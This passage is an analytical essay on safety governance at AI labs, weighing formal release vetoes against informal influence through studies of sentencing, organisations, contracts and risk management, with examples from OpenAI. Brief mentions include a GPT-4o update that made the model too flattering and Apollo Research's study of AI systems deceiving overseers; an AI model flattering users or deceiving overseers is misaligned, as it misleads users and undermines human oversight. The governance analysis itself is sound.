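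Miethe tested this view in Minnesota, where conditions strongly favoured a shift of discretion from judges to prosecutors. The state's sentencing guidelines, in force from 1980, bound judges tightly and based sentences only on the severity of the offence and the offender's record, but they did not restrict prosecutors. He compared 1,273 felony cases from two years before the guidelines with 1,369 from the first eighteen months under them and 1,738 from the following year. If discretion had moved to prosecutors, plea bargaining should have become more common, and a defendant's race, sex, employment or marital status should have predicted the bargains better than before. These changes should also have been larger in the later period under the guidelines, after people had time to adapt. Miethe concluded that displacement of discretion was not inevitable and had not undone the reform.

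He had anticipated some of the reasons. Prosecutors work every day with the same judges and defence lawyers, and those relationships restrain them even where the law doesn't. They may also expect to be the target of the next reform. Both reasons could apply to a product manager who has to classify a model and will need the testers' help again next month. If so, informal ties would help protect a review, though this view treats them as a way around it.

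Later researchers who compared counties in Maryland with the county around Seattle contradicted Miethe and found that strict guidelines shifted substantial discretion to prosecutors. Defendants pleaded down from a felony to a misdemeanour more often in the Maryland counties, but these bargains affected sentences more in Seattle, so a simple count of them would have been misleading. *Displaced Discretion* notes that few such studies exist because data on what prosecutors do before a conviction are scarce. A lab's records probably have the same weakness, with plenty of detail on each model that went to review and very little on the ones that did not.

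Miethe cites the Minnesota sentencing commission's finding that prosecutors reduced charges more often in cases near the line between a suspended prison sentence and one the offender had to serve. At a lab, arguments would probably cluster in the same way around models near the threshold for review, because a model far above it is hard to reclassify without somebody noticing.

### Appointing an agreeable signatory

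People who want a model released may not need to bypass the signatory if they can help choose that person. One proposal for OpenAI would have given a veto over development and deployment to the chair of the Safety Advisory Group and to the head of the Preparedness team. A reply to it was that a veto changes who gets the job, so the right comparison is between whoever would hold the post with a veto and whoever would hold it without one. The person appointed without a veto might be more cautious, more independent or better at understanding the models.

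On this view, executives can tolerate a stubborn adviser because they can launch over her objections. Once she can block a launch, they have a reason to appoint someone more lenient. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten dangerous models come up for release. A tough adviser without a veto spots eight and talks the executives out of releasing half of those, so she stops four. A more lenient signatory with a veto stops every model that worries her, but only three do, so the lab stops fewer dangerous models despite giving the post more power. If five had worried her, the veto would have been an improvement. In general, the veto helps only if the share of dangerous models the new signatory blocks is larger than the share the old adviser spotted multiplied by her success rate in persuading executives.

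This may be the hardest of the mechanisms to detect, because everyone follows the procedure and the signatory believes what she signs. It also takes very little effort from those who want to launch. OpenAI's leadership already appoints the advisory group, so if the group acquired a veto, the mechanism could start working without any change to the appointment rules.

The strength of the effect depends a good deal on who makes the appointment. The OpenAI Foundation's choice of someone as respected as Paul Christiano for its safety committee does not fit the prediction well, although this is only one appointment and the nonprofit's board is not the launch side. The effect also depends on which posts candidates will accept. A researcher with a reputation to lose might refuse a post in which executives can ignore her but accept one with a veto. If so, the stronger post would attract the tougher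 person.

### Decoupling

The sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan gave a general account of why an organization's formal procedures may not determine its actual decisions. In *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), they argued that organizations often adopt official structures because outsiders expect them. Having the right departments and procedures makes a company look responsible, which brings it legitimacy and resources whether or not the procedures help with the work. Because following the procedures strictly might interfere with the work, the organization keeps them for outsiders to see and does the work separately. Meyer and Rowan called this decoupling.

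They also described how organizations keep the two apart. Organizations avoid close inspection, since an inspector might find the gap. They define their aims by category rather than result, as a hospital does when it counts the patients it treats instead of those it cures. Because the official rules no longer coordinate the work, staff have to sort things out among themselves, which makes personal relations more important. This last step, which the inverse pattern lacks, explains how formal structure and informal dealing could grow together.

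A lab has to satisfy many outsiders, including regulators in California and the EU. It could meet their requirements with a signatory who thoroughly reviews every model and then approves whatever the chief executive has already decided. The lab would count reviews completed, much as the hospital counts patients treated. A safety office set up in a hurry to satisfy a regulator, with too few staff to run its own tests, could drift into this role without anyone intending it, even if everyone involved was doing their best.

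Decoupling works only while outsiders judge the lab by its procedures. Outsiders tend to judge schools and hospital departments this way because their results are slow and hard to measure. But a released model has millions of users, and some failures show within days, as OpenAI found when an update made GPT-4o too flattering. Other dangers may never show, or may show only once, and outsiders have little except the procedures by which to judge those. The lab's employees are harder to satisfy with paperwork than a regulator is, because they can see both the paperwork and the informal discussions.

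### Comparisons, reforms and a fixed stock of influence

Organizations with little formal hierarchy differ from bureaucracies in many other ways, which could explain the inverse pattern. They are often younger and smaller, and a young lab in which everyone knows the founder would run on personal influence whatever its rules were. Even a perfect inverse relation between organizations would therefore not show what happens when a lab adds one compulsory signature. In the work on sentencing, the comparison between places found substantial displacement, but Miethe's comparison of one state before and after its reform did not.

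Defenders of the view can best reply by giving up the claim of a general pattern while keeping the mechanisms. Early bargaining, disputes over classification, selective appointment and decoupling don't depend on any general law about hierarchy, and the European figures do cover the same institutions over a decade. The view then becomes a narrower claim about what a launch side can do when it has particular opportunities, some of which a lab could remove.

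A second weakness of the hydraulic image is that it treats influence as a fixed quantity, when influence can grow or shrink overall. Miethe called the supposed effect "zero-sum". *Hybrid institutional complexes in global governance* compares two kinds of international arrangement in which several institutions deal with the same problem. Both have little formal hierarchy, but the kind with more varied members has more informal hierarchy, partly because some institutions defer to others' expertise. The amount of formal hierarchy therefore does not determine the amount of informal hierarchy. At a lab, a new safety office might give weight to test results that nobody had read before, and the chief executive might read them without losing any influence.

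Defenders of the view can answer that a contested release is a special case. The total amount of influence in a company may not be fixed, but when safety staff want to hold a model back and the launch side wants it released on schedule, one side has to give way. This answer is good but incomplete, because a lab can also release the model late, to fewer customers or with some functions switched off, which gives each side part of what it wanted. Even when one side must lose, the argument does not show that it will be the safety staff. They probably will lose if the launch side sets the schedule, classifies the models and appoints the signatory. The prediction is much weaker for a lab where someone else does those things.

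## The view that informal authority is borrowed and only a formal power secures it

Suppose a chief executive has postponed several launches because a safety researcher asked him to. He can still launch over her objections, so her authority lasts only as long as he chooses not to. Some people conclude that safety staff need a formal power to block a release, and that trust and reputation are a poor substitute. If so, safety staff have little to lose from a compulsory sign-off with a real veto, because executives could always withdraw the informal authority they had.

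### Authority on loan

Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (1999) make an economic argument for this view in *Informal Authority in Organizations*. They assert that a boss can always overturn a subordinate's decision, so formal authority exists only at the top. The boss can still promise to let the subordinate decide. No court will enforce the promise, but the boss may keep it because they would lose more than they gained by breaking it. Economists call such a promise a relational contract.

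In a simplified model, the chief executive promises to let safety staff settle contested releases, and in return the lab gets something worth V to him every quarter, such as candid warnings and experienced researchers who stay. If he overrules the staff once, he gains whatever the launch is worth to him, but they stop trusting him and he loses V in every later quarter. He cares less about later quarters than about this one, so a benefit next quarter is worth δ times the same benefit now, where δ is a discount factor between 0 and 1, and a benefit the quarter after is worth δ² times as much. His total loss is therefore δV + δ²V + δ³V + …, which equals δV/(1−δ). He keeps his promise as long as the one-off gain from overruling is no larger than that.

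With V = 10 and δ = 0.9, the limit is 9 divided by 0.1, or 90. Safety staff can hold up a launch worth 50 or 80 to him, but the arrangement fails for a launch worth 200, even if he was sincere when he made the promise.

This result is worrying for a lab because the launches its executives value most may well involve its most capable models, which are also likely to be the most dangerous. Safety staff also can't learn much about the limit from past success. If they have won ten arguments over launches worth 50, they know that the limit is at least 50, but not whether it is anywhere near 200.

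The limit is also very sensitive to how much the chief executive cares about the future. It falls to 40 if δ is 0.8 and to 10 if δ is 0.5, and δ would have to be above 0.95 for the promise to survive the launch worth 200. In AI there is a particular reason to expect a low δ. Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, cites an OpenAI prediction that AI might be able to fully automate AI research within 18 months, and thinks it could take anywhere from several months to several years. An executive who expects the race between labs to be decided that soon has few later quarters in which to miss his researchers' goodwill. (On the other hand, he might value their warnings more as the models become more dangerous, which would raise V.)

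The formula assumes that the staff never forgive him. If they trust him again after three quarters, he loses only 9 + 8.1 + 7.3, and the limit drops to about 24. He also loses less if he can replace resentful staff with new ones who don't know the history, or if nobody finds out that he overruled anyone. He can lose more if the staff can easily leave, as when he overrules a researcher whom three rival labs would hire tomorrow, but whoever does her job next doesn't inherit that protection.

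The boss's temptation to break the promise also depends on what the boss knows. Baker, Gibbons and Murphy compare two situations that differ in who has which information, and find that information affects decisions partly by changing this temptation. A chief executive who gets a weekly estimate of the revenue lost to a delay will probably find it harder to wait than one who doesn't.

### Who knows enough to decide

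Safety staff can also have influence because they know things that the chief executive does not. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) examines this kind of influence, distinguishing formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. The paper follows Weber's observation that officials can largely control an organisation they don't own.

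In their model, a superior and a subordinate choose one of several projects, or none. At first neither knows what the projects are worth, but each can put effort into finding out. The superior succeeds with probability E and the subordinate with probability e. A superior who has found out picks the project she likes best. If only the subordinate has found out, he proposes his favourite and she approves it, because choosing blindly could be much worse. The subordinate then has real authority without any formal right. This happens with probability (1−E) × e, the chance that she doesn't know multiplied by the chance that he does.

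At a lab, the "projects" could be the forms a release might take, such as a full launch, a limited preview or a launch three months later. Suppose, with invented numbers, that leadership is informed about a release with probability 0.3 and safety staff with probability 0.8. While leadership holds the formal right to decide, safety staff still settle the cases where they are informed and leadership is not, which is 56% of them (0.7 × 0.8). If safety staff hold the right instead, they settle every case they are informed about, or 80%.

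However, much of what safety staff know comes from colleagues. An engineer who would mention an odd test result at lunch may be less willing to mention it to somebody who can stop her launch. If colleagues stop telling safety staff things, and the probability that safety staff are informed falls to 0.4, they settle only 40% of cases, fewer than when they had no formal right.

| | Leadership holds the right; staff informed with probability 0.8 | Safety staff hold the right; informed with probability 0.8 | Safety staff hold the right; informed with probability 0.4 |
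|---|---|---|---|
| Safety staff settle | 56% | 80% | 40% |
| Leadership settles | 30% | 6% | 18% |
| Nobody is informed | 14% | 14% | 42% |

In the last two columns, leadership still settles some cases because uninformed safety staff accept the proposal of an informed leadership. The formal right matters only when both sides are informed. This happens in 0.3 × 0.8, or 24%, of cases, which accounts for the difference between 56% and 80%.

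Once safety staff hold the right, the share of cases they settle equals their probability of being informed, so they gain only if that probability stays above 0.56. A fall from 0.8 to 0.56 is a fall of 30%, which matches leadership's own probability of being informed, 0.3. The two match whatever the numbers. If leadership knew the facts in only 10% of cases, safety staff would already settle 72% without the right, and losing more than a tenth of their information would leave them worse off with it. If leadership knew the facts in 60% of cases, safety staff would settle just 32% without the right, and they could lose more than half of their information and still gain from having it. A veto is therefore most valuable in a lab whose executives understand the models well enough to overrule people on the substance, which probably describes several of the leading labs better than it describes an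 ordinary large company.

### Whether a formal right makes people better informed

The fall to 0.4 is an addition to Aghion and Tirole's model. They found the opposite effect, that a subordinate given the formal right works harder to become informed. If his superior can overrule him, some of his effort is wasted, because she may also have become informed and will then do what she prefers. When she can't overrule him, his effort is more likely to affect the decision, and she has less reason to investigate. A safety team with a veto might therefore run more tests than one that can only advise, and its probability of being informed might rise above 0.8.

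The two predictions differ because they rest on different assumptions about where safety staff get their information. A formal right should help staff if they learn mostly from their own tests, but it may hurt them if they learn mostly from what colleagues volunteer.

Aghion and Tirole consider volunteered information in an extension of their model, where the subordinate can make it easier for the superior to find out the facts. A well-informed superior makes the choice herself, so the subordinate helps only if he expects her choice to give him a share of what he wants that is larger than his own probability of being informed. Suppose a safety office has the final say over releases and the product team is the subordinate. If the product team knows the facts in 80% of cases and expects an informed safety office to give it half of what it wants, it does better by keeping quiet. If it expected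 to get 90%, it would help.

The same extension has a more encouraging result for safety staff. People with the formal right never lose by sharing what they know, because nobody can use that information to overrule them. A researcher with a veto can therefore raise an early suspicion at once, while one without a veto may keep it to herself until the evidence is strong, for fear of giving the launch team time to prepare a rebuttal.

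The model also helps explain why leaders seldom hand over the right to decide. Suppose the option that safety staff prefer is worth, on average, 75% as much to leadership as its own favourite. Leadership then gets 72% of the best possible result if it keeps the right and 66% if it gives the right away, using the probabilities in the first two columns of the table and ignoring the cost of investigating. Safety staff would have to become informed in more than 93% of cases for leadership to gain from delegating. Aghion and Tirole expect superiors to delegate mainly the decisions that matter little to them and a good deal to the subordinate. The launch of a lab's best model is hardly such a decision. At OpenAI, for example, the Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations and leadership makes the final decision.

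### Interests and defaults

These figures all depend on the two sides wanting similar enough things. An uninformed superior approves the subordinate's proposal because she expects a reasonably good result from it, and Aghion and Tirole assume that each side gains something from the other's favourite project. If executives think that safety staff would object to any launch whatever the evidence, they have no reason to defer to an objection they can't assess. The 56% figure would then be far too high, the true figure might be close to zero, and safety staff would need the formal right much more. The model probably describes ordinary releases better than bitterly contested ones.

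They also assume that nothing goes ahead if nobody is informed, because at least one project is bad enough for each side that neither would choose at random. A lab with a launch date may instead release the model unless somebody finds a reason not to. In the illustration, nobody is informed in 14% of cases at first and in 42% after colleagues go quiet. Those 42% are delays if the lab holds unexamined models, but if it ships them, it releases 42% of its models without anybody knowing whether they are safe, even though safety staff hold the formal right.

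A proposed US framework has this second kind of default. It would require the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation to evaluate models before release. But the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that the center could not block a release and that developers could ship if the center missed a deadline. The institute concluded that the requirement would be only as binding as the center's capacity allowed.

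An overworked signatory inside a lab has a similar problem. The launch team proposes a release and she, as the superior, approves it. If she is informed on 20% of releases and the launch team on 90%, the team decides 0.8 × 0.9, or 72% of cases, although nothing can go out without her signature. Aghion and Tirole list overload and urgency among the factors that shift real authority to subordinates. When a product will soon be obsolete, delaying it to investigate loses much of its value, so the superior checks briefly and approves.

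But even an uninformed signatory has one advantage over an adviser. Aghion and Tirole mention in a footnote that if some possible projects would do real harm, an uninformed superior can withhold approval until the subordinate shows her evidence that rules those out. This works only with what they call hard information, which she can verify once she has it. A signatory could refuse to sign until she sees the raw results of a hacking test, and the launch team would have to produce them. She couldn't verify an engineer's assurance that the model "seems fine." An adviser can ask for the same test results, but she can't delay the launch until she gets them.

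### Who wants a binding power

Akash makes the plainest argument for a veto inside a lab in *OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, a blog post about the first version of OpenAI's safety rules. The post proposes giving vetoes to the chair of the Safety Advisory Group and the head of the Preparedness team. Akash argues that if the chief executive thinks a model is safe but one of these two thinks it has an unacceptably high chance of causing a catastrophe, the disagreement is itself a good reason to hold the model back.

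The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz had made a related criticism in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*. He worried that the structure had no veto points and treated decisions to proceed and to halt symmetrically. A veto removes that symmetry because one person can then halt a launch but cannot approve one alone.

Suppose three people each spot half of all dangerous models and wrongly object to a tenth of the safe ones, and they make their mistakes independently. If any one of them can block a release, the lab stops 87.5% of its dangerous models but also about 27% of its safe ones. If blocking takes two of the three, it stops 50% of the dangerous models and only about 3% of the safe ones. Whether the veto is worthwhile depends on how much worse a catastrophe is than a delay, and people who want vetoes generally think it is vastly worse. In practice, the three would have read the same reports and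 would tend to miss the same things, so a real lab should expect a smaller benefit.

Mowshowitz also observed that, in theory, if one person makes decisions and another has the right to overrule them, the second person is really deciding. This is close to Baker, Gibbons and Murphy's premise. He doubted that the theory would hold so neatly for OpenAI's board, and asked how anyone could ensure that the directors were fully informed and felt able to press what he called their overrule button. The right to overrule gives no protection if directors are afraid to use it, and a new director with few allies may be as reluctant to block a launch as a junior researcher is to object to one.

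Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) at Apollo Research, which studies whether AI systems deceive their overseers, recommend in *AI Behind Closed Doors* that each AI company set up a board and a team to oversee internal deployment. These two bodies would supervise decisions about using models inside the company and enforce its safety policies through technical monitoring and human review. The researchers are concerned that labs will use their most advanced systems internally first, possibly to automate AI research, and may never sell them. A researcher whose influence depends on colleagues asking her opinion before a public launch might then have no chance to use it. The proposed bodies would do more than advise, since they would supervise and enforce, although the summary of the proposal doesn't mention a veto over each decision.

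Other people look for a formal check outside the company. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported in June that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had called for independent auditors with effective veto power. A Tech Policy Press commentary on the White House's plan to vet AI models cited Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos as an example of how much depends on a few executives' discretion. It argued that a system is not really a safety regime if it depends on which chief executive is in charge. On that reasoning, even a chief executive's good decision is weak evidence of safety, since a successor could decide differently under the same rules.

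### Taking a formal power back

One objection is that a lab can revoke a formal power too. OpenAI has acknowledged that frontier labs largely set their own rules for managing frontier risks, and a lab that adds a veto to its rules can usually remove it. Baker, Gibbons and Murphy's premise that a boss can always overturn a subordinate's decision strengthens this objection. If the premise holds, a veto inside a company is also borrowed, and their argument supports internal vetoes less than it first seems to.

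A lab can also keep the rule but change the post that holds the power or the person in it. One of the two vetoes that Akash proposed would have gone to the head of the Preparedness team. Constantin (2026) recounted in *OpenAI preparedness team* that OpenAI disputes a report that it has since disbanded that team. If a team with a veto is split up, the chief executive is likely to decide who inherits the veto.

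It is simpler still to fire the employee who holds the veto, since she can lose her job like any other employee. OpenAI fired three safety researchers in October 2026, alleging a breach of trust (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, 2026). The three reject this account, and Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that their firing had made former colleagues afraid to speak. The dispute was not about a release veto.

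People who favour a binding power can reply that it is useful even if it isn't permanent, as long as it is hard to take back. Aghion and Tirole describe "contingent delegation", in which a subordinate acts without prior approval and the superior can step in afterwards only with great difficulty. The superior therefore intervenes only when a great deal is at stake. One of their examples is a president, whose powers a legislature can remove only through impeachment.

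If the chief executive loses c by revoking the veto, on top of the trust he loses, the earlier condition changes, and he respects the veto as long as the gain from overruling is at most δV/(1−δ) + c. Without c, the limit was 90, so the veto protects against the launch worth 200 only if c is at least 110. If he can rewrite the rule alone, he faces some embarrassment and perhaps a few resignations. If the change needs a public vote of the board, c is probably higher. It is higher again if, as with the OpenAI committee's power to halt a release, he would have to break or renegotiate an agreement with two attorneys general. Whether the veto is called formal therefore matters less than who has to agree to change it and whether anyone outside the company would see the change.

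The surest way to make c large is to put the power outside the company, as Amodei suggests, where the chief executive can neither fire the holder nor reorganise her department. But outsiders usually know less. The Tech Policy Press commentary notes that most of the researchers able to evaluate frontier systems work for the labs that build them, and argues that a federal review, staffed by the intelligence agencies and influenced by the industry, would be no improvement. In the illustration, outside auditors with a veto would have to be informed about more than 56% of releases to settle more of them than trusted insiders did with no formal power. Access therefore matters as much as the veto. According to Korbak and colleagues, Sam Altman publicly committed OpenAI on 12 September 2026 to giving independent evaluators ongoing access like that of employees. They feared that the company would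 use their firing as a reason to give outside auditors much less access. OpenAI controls that access, so for now the auditors' knowledge also depends on the company.

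## The view that formal and informal authority strengthen each other

A safety officer who can veto a release still relies on engineers to tell her what is wrong with the model. A trusted researcher without a veto can delay a release only if executives agree to wait. Some research on workplaces suggests that each kind of authority supplies what the other lacks. A rule entitles safety staff to ask questions, but they need their colleagues' trust to get honest answers. If that is right, a lab that makes sign-off compulsory could have a more effective safety network, provided colleagues still talk to the people who sign.

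A formal rule could strengthen informal authority by increasing people's trust in safety staff or by making existing trust more useful. The difference matters because a rule might damage trust and still make a lab safer. For example, suppose a hypothetical lab faces ten dangerous models. It stops one with neither a veto nor trusted safety staff, three with a veto alone, four with trust alone and eight with both. If the number it stops under a veto rises evenly with trust, from three to eight, adding the veto makes the lab safer as long as staff keep more than a fifth of the trust they had. If the lab stopped only five models with both, staff would have to keep more than half.

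### Two groups with the same powers

Huising (*To Hive or to Hold?*, 2015) compared two groups of safety professionals at an American research university that she calls Eastern. Health physicists oversaw radioactive materials, and biosafety officers oversaw viruses, toxins and other biological materials. The groups had similar expertise and the same legal mandate. A laboratory needed an internal licence to work with either kind of material, and the head of the relevant group chaired the committee that approved the laboratory's plans, an approval close to a safety sign-off.

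The groups differed in their daily work. The biosafety officers reviewed research plans, read scientific journals, trained researchers and inspected laboratories once a year. They left waste, supplies and spills to contractors, other departments and the laboratories. The health physicists did all of this work for radioactive materials and inspected each laboratory at least every two weeks. Huising traces the difference to the preferences of the people who founded the groups in 1949 and 1977, rather than to the materials or the workload.

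For decades the difference had no visible effect. Then, after the US Environmental Protection Agency inspected Eastern in 1999, the university agreed to create a formal management system that would transfer daily responsibility for safety rules from the professionals to the academic departments. The system also gave researchers a way to take complaints to managers. In the 71 laboratories that both groups oversaw, Huising recorded seven complaints about the health physicists, who settled all of them on the spot. Of the 13 complaints about the biosafety officers, 11 reached managers, who used them to make the officers write down their procedures and then handed oversight of much of the work to the departments.

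Health physicists and biosafety officers, for example, both required researchers to keep laboratory doors closed, and researchers disliked the rule whoever enforced it. One said that people in her laboratory would have to close the doors about 40 times a day. A health physicist who found a door open listened to the complaints, sympathised, insisted on the rule and looked in again over the next two days. The biosafety officers raised the matter at annual inspections. When complaints about them reached managers, the officers admitted that no regulation required closed doors, and the university changed the policy. Managers never examined the health physicists' version of the rule. Good personal relations also brought the health physicists more formal responsibility when managers transferred the disposal of contaminated needles and glass to them from the biosafety officers, with extra staff and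 money for the work.

At Eastern, contrary to the inverse pattern, personal relations mattered more as formal structure grew, because people now had somewhere to take their complaints. A compulsory sign-off could have the same effect in an AI lab. A product team that dislikes a customary safety test can only complain informally, but if the sign-off comes with an appeal procedure, ten appeals against the same test make a case for dropping it.

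The study also offers some evidence that people will volunteer information to someone who can block their work. The health physicists could make trouble for a laboratory, yet researchers told them a great deal. The health physicists once lent their own laboratory space to a professor during a renovation, and he later gave one of them information about his department and others that the health physicist considered invaluable. Another health physicist, with 40 years of experience, watched for tension in laboratories close to publishing, because people made mistakes then. A signatory who helps engineers repair a broken test the week before a launch might pick up similar signs.

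However, Huising shows that the health physicists kept their authority, not that their laboratories were safer. Their method also relied on fixing problems privately. One of them said approvingly that when you fix something yourself, "there is no record". The lack of a record is harmless when the problem is a misplaced coffee cup, but it would leave a board reviewing a model release with nothing to read. The stakes were also much lower, since closing a door takes a researcher only a few seconds. Favors such as borrowed laboratory space are unlikely to persuade a chief executive to give up a launch he badly wants.

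### New officials without standing

The university's new safety coordinators had the opposite problem, since they had official responsibilities but nobody yet had much reason to listen to them. Huising and Silbey (2011), in *Governing the gap*, used six years of fieldwork at Eastern to describe how they coped. Each department had a coordinator or shared one. The coordinators inspected laboratories and persuaded researchers to correct problems, but they knew less than the established specialists, who ignored them as much as they could. Their checklist asked whether chemicals were stored "appropriately" without defining the word. A department administrator observed that they lost face whenever they could not answer a question.

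One question was what researchers could pour down the sink. The specialists gave conflicting advice, so the coordinators discussed the problem at weekly meetings and asked anyone who might know, including scientists, maintenance staff, and one coordinator's spouse, who knew how much bleach disinfects blood. They found that many scientists believed a treatment system in the basement purified whatever they poured away. Some buildings did have one, but scientists had kept the habit when they moved to buildings that didn't. The specialists knew about the drains and had adjusted their advice to each laboratory without explaining why.

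The coordinators wanted one standard rule for what could go down the drain. Eastern put a sticker above its laboratory sinks listing 11 categories of permitted substances, and researchers had to bottle everything else. The specialists objected that no single list could suit every laboratory, but they were overruled. Their influence had rested partly on knowledge they kept to themselves, and the coordinators, whose positions were new, had gathered enough of it to manage without them. This is a warning for an AI lab's existing safety network, because formal and informal authority may well strengthen each other for newcomers rather than for the people already in the network.

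(The drain question is also one of the 11 complaints about the biosafety officers that reached managers, so the two studies overlap and do not confirm each other independently.)

Huising and Silbey credit formal law as well as personal relationships. They argue that the coordinators' informal practices would not have existed, or had any legitimacy, without the law's authority. They also name three conditions they consider necessary but not sufficient. The coordinators knew that the Environmental Protection Agency would return to check. They had plenty of unscheduled time, because their job description fixed little beyond two inspections a year and some meetings. And their superiors left them free to investigate and to argue with the heads of the safety office. When the agency came back in the seventh year, it accepted that people did not always follow every rule perfectly, but was satisfied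 that the university could now find problems and respond to them.

Time may be the hardest of these for an AI lab to provide. A signatory with four days to review a model will read the test report but is unlikely to discover that the engineers have misunderstood what a safeguard does.

### Risk managers and their tools

*How experts gain influence*, by Mikes, Hall and Millo, compares the risk-management groups of two British banks, which it calls Saxon and Anglo. The groups had equal official standing, but Saxon's took part in critical work throughout the bank, while Anglo's had little visibility outside its own specialties. The paper identifies four skills that help experts gain influence: trailblazing, toolmaking, teamwork and translation. Saxon's risk managers were strong in all four and Anglo's in only some.

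*How do risk managers become influential?* (Hall, Mikes and Millo, 2015) reports five years of research at two UK banks. Its main subject is toolmaking, which covers how risk managers adopt, use and rework tools. Earlier accounting research had explained experts' influence by organizational structure and personal connections. A tool's influence does not fit wholly into either explanation, because a tool may spread through personal contact but can keep affecting decisions after its maker has left.

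The testers who had doubts about the GPT-4o update had no such tool. If they had already built a test for flattery that product staff used every week, their objection would probably have been harder to overrule, and OpenAI could later have made passing the test a condition of sign-off. Building tests may be one of the better ways for a safety network to prepare for a formal review. The evidence from the two banks doesn't establish how much difference building tools makes, since managers may also be more willing to adopt tools from a group that already has influence.

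A survey of bank risk teams in *Enterprise Risk*, a benchmarking series from the trade publication Risk.net, found that formal veto rights were concentrated among the largest lenders, where teams used them only as a last resort. This fits the view that having a veto gives risk managers more influence in ordinary conversation, so they rarely need to use it, but it fits equally well with risk managers being afraid to use it. The number of vetoes can't show which explanation is right, but it would help to know how often bankers changed a plan after a risk manager objected.

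### Fairness checklists at AI companies

By 2020, AI practitioners were discussing a modest version of compulsory review. For *Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI*, Madaio, Stark and colleagues (2020) worked with 48 practitioners to design a fairness checklist, which addresses whether an AI system serves some groups of people worse than others. Many organizations had published ethical principles too abstract to put into practice. The researchers concluded that a checklist could turn ad hoc efforts into a regular process and empower individual advocates.

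If the checklist requires a fairness discussion, anyone who wants to skip it has to explain why. Without that requirement, an engineer who wants the discussion has to ask her colleagues for a favour. But the practitioners were helping to design a procedure, so their views are evidence only of what they hoped it would do. Madaio and colleagues also warned that companies might misuse checklists that did not meet practitioners' needs.

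Later research suggests that such a procedure needs a lot of informal work. In *Tinker, Tailor, Configure, Customize*, Madaio, Chen and colleagues study how AI practitioners adapt a general-purpose checklist to their own circumstances, and write that such checklists can be too vague to use. Eastern's coordinators had a similar problem with the word "appropriately". Deng, Yildirim and colleagues (2023) studied 23 practitioners at 17 companies and found that they went beyond their job descriptions to explain abstract fairness concepts to colleagues in other roles and to align expectations about how to evaluate a system.

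If model safety works similarly, a lab could weaken its sign-off by defining the safety officer's job too narrowly. An officer whose manager counts only completed reviews has little reason to explain a test to the product team, even if doing so would prevent a dispute later. But none of these fairness studies shows what happens when an advocate with a checklist confronts an executive who wants to launch anyway.

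### Contracts between companies

Research on business contracts, which has far more cases to draw on than research on AI labs, has asked whether formal rules replace trust or reinforce it. A detailed contract might signal distrust and drive out goodwill, but it might also settle the awkward points in advance and make it easier for the two companies to cooperate on everything else.

In *Do Formal Contracts and Relational Governance Function as Substitutes or Complements?*, Poppo and Zenger (2002) examined companies that bought information services from outside suppliers. They found that more customised contracts were associated with closer cooperation, and that companies performed better when they combined the two. Cao and Lumineau (2015) pooled 149 studies of 33,051 relationships between organizations and found that contracts, trust and shared norms were jointly associated with better performance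 and less opportunism.

These results are evidence against the idea that formal rules generally destroy trust. They are weaker evidence that rules create trust, because companies that expect to work together for years have good reason both to write a careful contract and to build a friendly relationship.

The findings on contracts between companies also apply only partly to authority inside one company. Two companies both agree to their contract, a court can enforce it, and either can usually take its business elsewhere when it ends. A sign-off rule binds a product team that may never have agreed to it, courts will not normally enforce it, and the chief executive can often rewrite it. The benefit of clarity probably still applies, because a product manager who learns early which tests the signatory will require has less reason to resent her for requiring them later. Otherwise, the research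 applies better to a lab's dealings with outsiders, such as an agreement that gives independent auditors access to its models or OpenAI's commitments to two attorneys general.

### Successful cases and close signatories

Researchers may be more likely to study places where rules and relationships work well together. Huising and Silbey chose Eastern, a university that was committed to its new system and had given it abundant resources, because they wanted an exemplary case. An organization that admits ethnographers for six years probably also believes it has little to hide. The Eastern study therefore can't show how often formal and informal authority reinforce each other, and they are much less likely to do so in a lab racing a competitor to launch a model.

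The objection is weaker against the comparisons between groups. The biosafety officers and health physicists oversaw the same laboratories at the same university, but only the health physicists kept their authority. Anglo's risk managers had little influence, although their position was nominally equal to that of Saxon's risk managers. But these are only two pairs, and Huising developed her explanation after seeing the results, so it needs testing elsewhere.

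Even in the exemplary case, informal authority was fragile. A few coordinators never joined the group that shared information, and some of them left within months. Senior administrators credited the most successful coordinators' personal talents and did not notice how much those coordinators had learned from one another. Lab managers who made the same mistake might cancel the weekly meeting to save time and not understand why their best safety officer then became less effective.

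Closeness to the technical work is the best-supported condition. Under its written procedure, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group looks more like the biosafety officers than the health physicists, because it works from other people's reports. Some of its members may know the model first-hand, but the procedure doesn't require it. A signatory closer to the work would run some of the tests herself, or at least sit with the people who do.

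But a signatory who spends every day with a launch team may come to feel the same pressure to meet its deadline. The health physicists avoided some of this risk because they worked for the university's administration rather than for the scientists whose laboratories they inspected. The equivalent in an AI lab would be a signatory who works among the engineers but whose pay, promotion and reappointment depend on someone who isn't responsible for the launch.

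## Can people get round a compulsory review?

A compulsory safety review stops a dangerous model only if reviewers get the model before users do. People who expect authority to move into informal channels think those determined to launch will usually find a way around the review. For example, a partner can launch the model first, or an executive can declare it exempt. People who want safety staff to have binding power expect a written rule to hold more often than a trusted colleague's objection, because breaking the rule is harder to explain away.

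The best evidence from inside a lab comes from OpenAI, because a lawsuit and several years of reporting have exposed how one of its compulsory reviews worked. This evidence is skewed, because reviews that everyone respected don't make the news and evasions that nobody noticed aren't recorded. We can therefore learn much more from the known cases about how people get round a review than about how often they do.

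### The Deployment Safety Board

OpenAI once shared a Deployment Safety Board with Microsoft, its main commercial partner. In a statement for the UK's AI Safety Summit, Microsoft (2023) said the board's processes began in 2021, before any law required them. The two companies agreed on capability levels that would trigger a review before a model's first release or its "downstream deployment", which would include its use in a Microsoft product. Staff prepared documents for the board on how they had identified, measured and managed the model's risks. Microsoft then separately reviewed the finished product.

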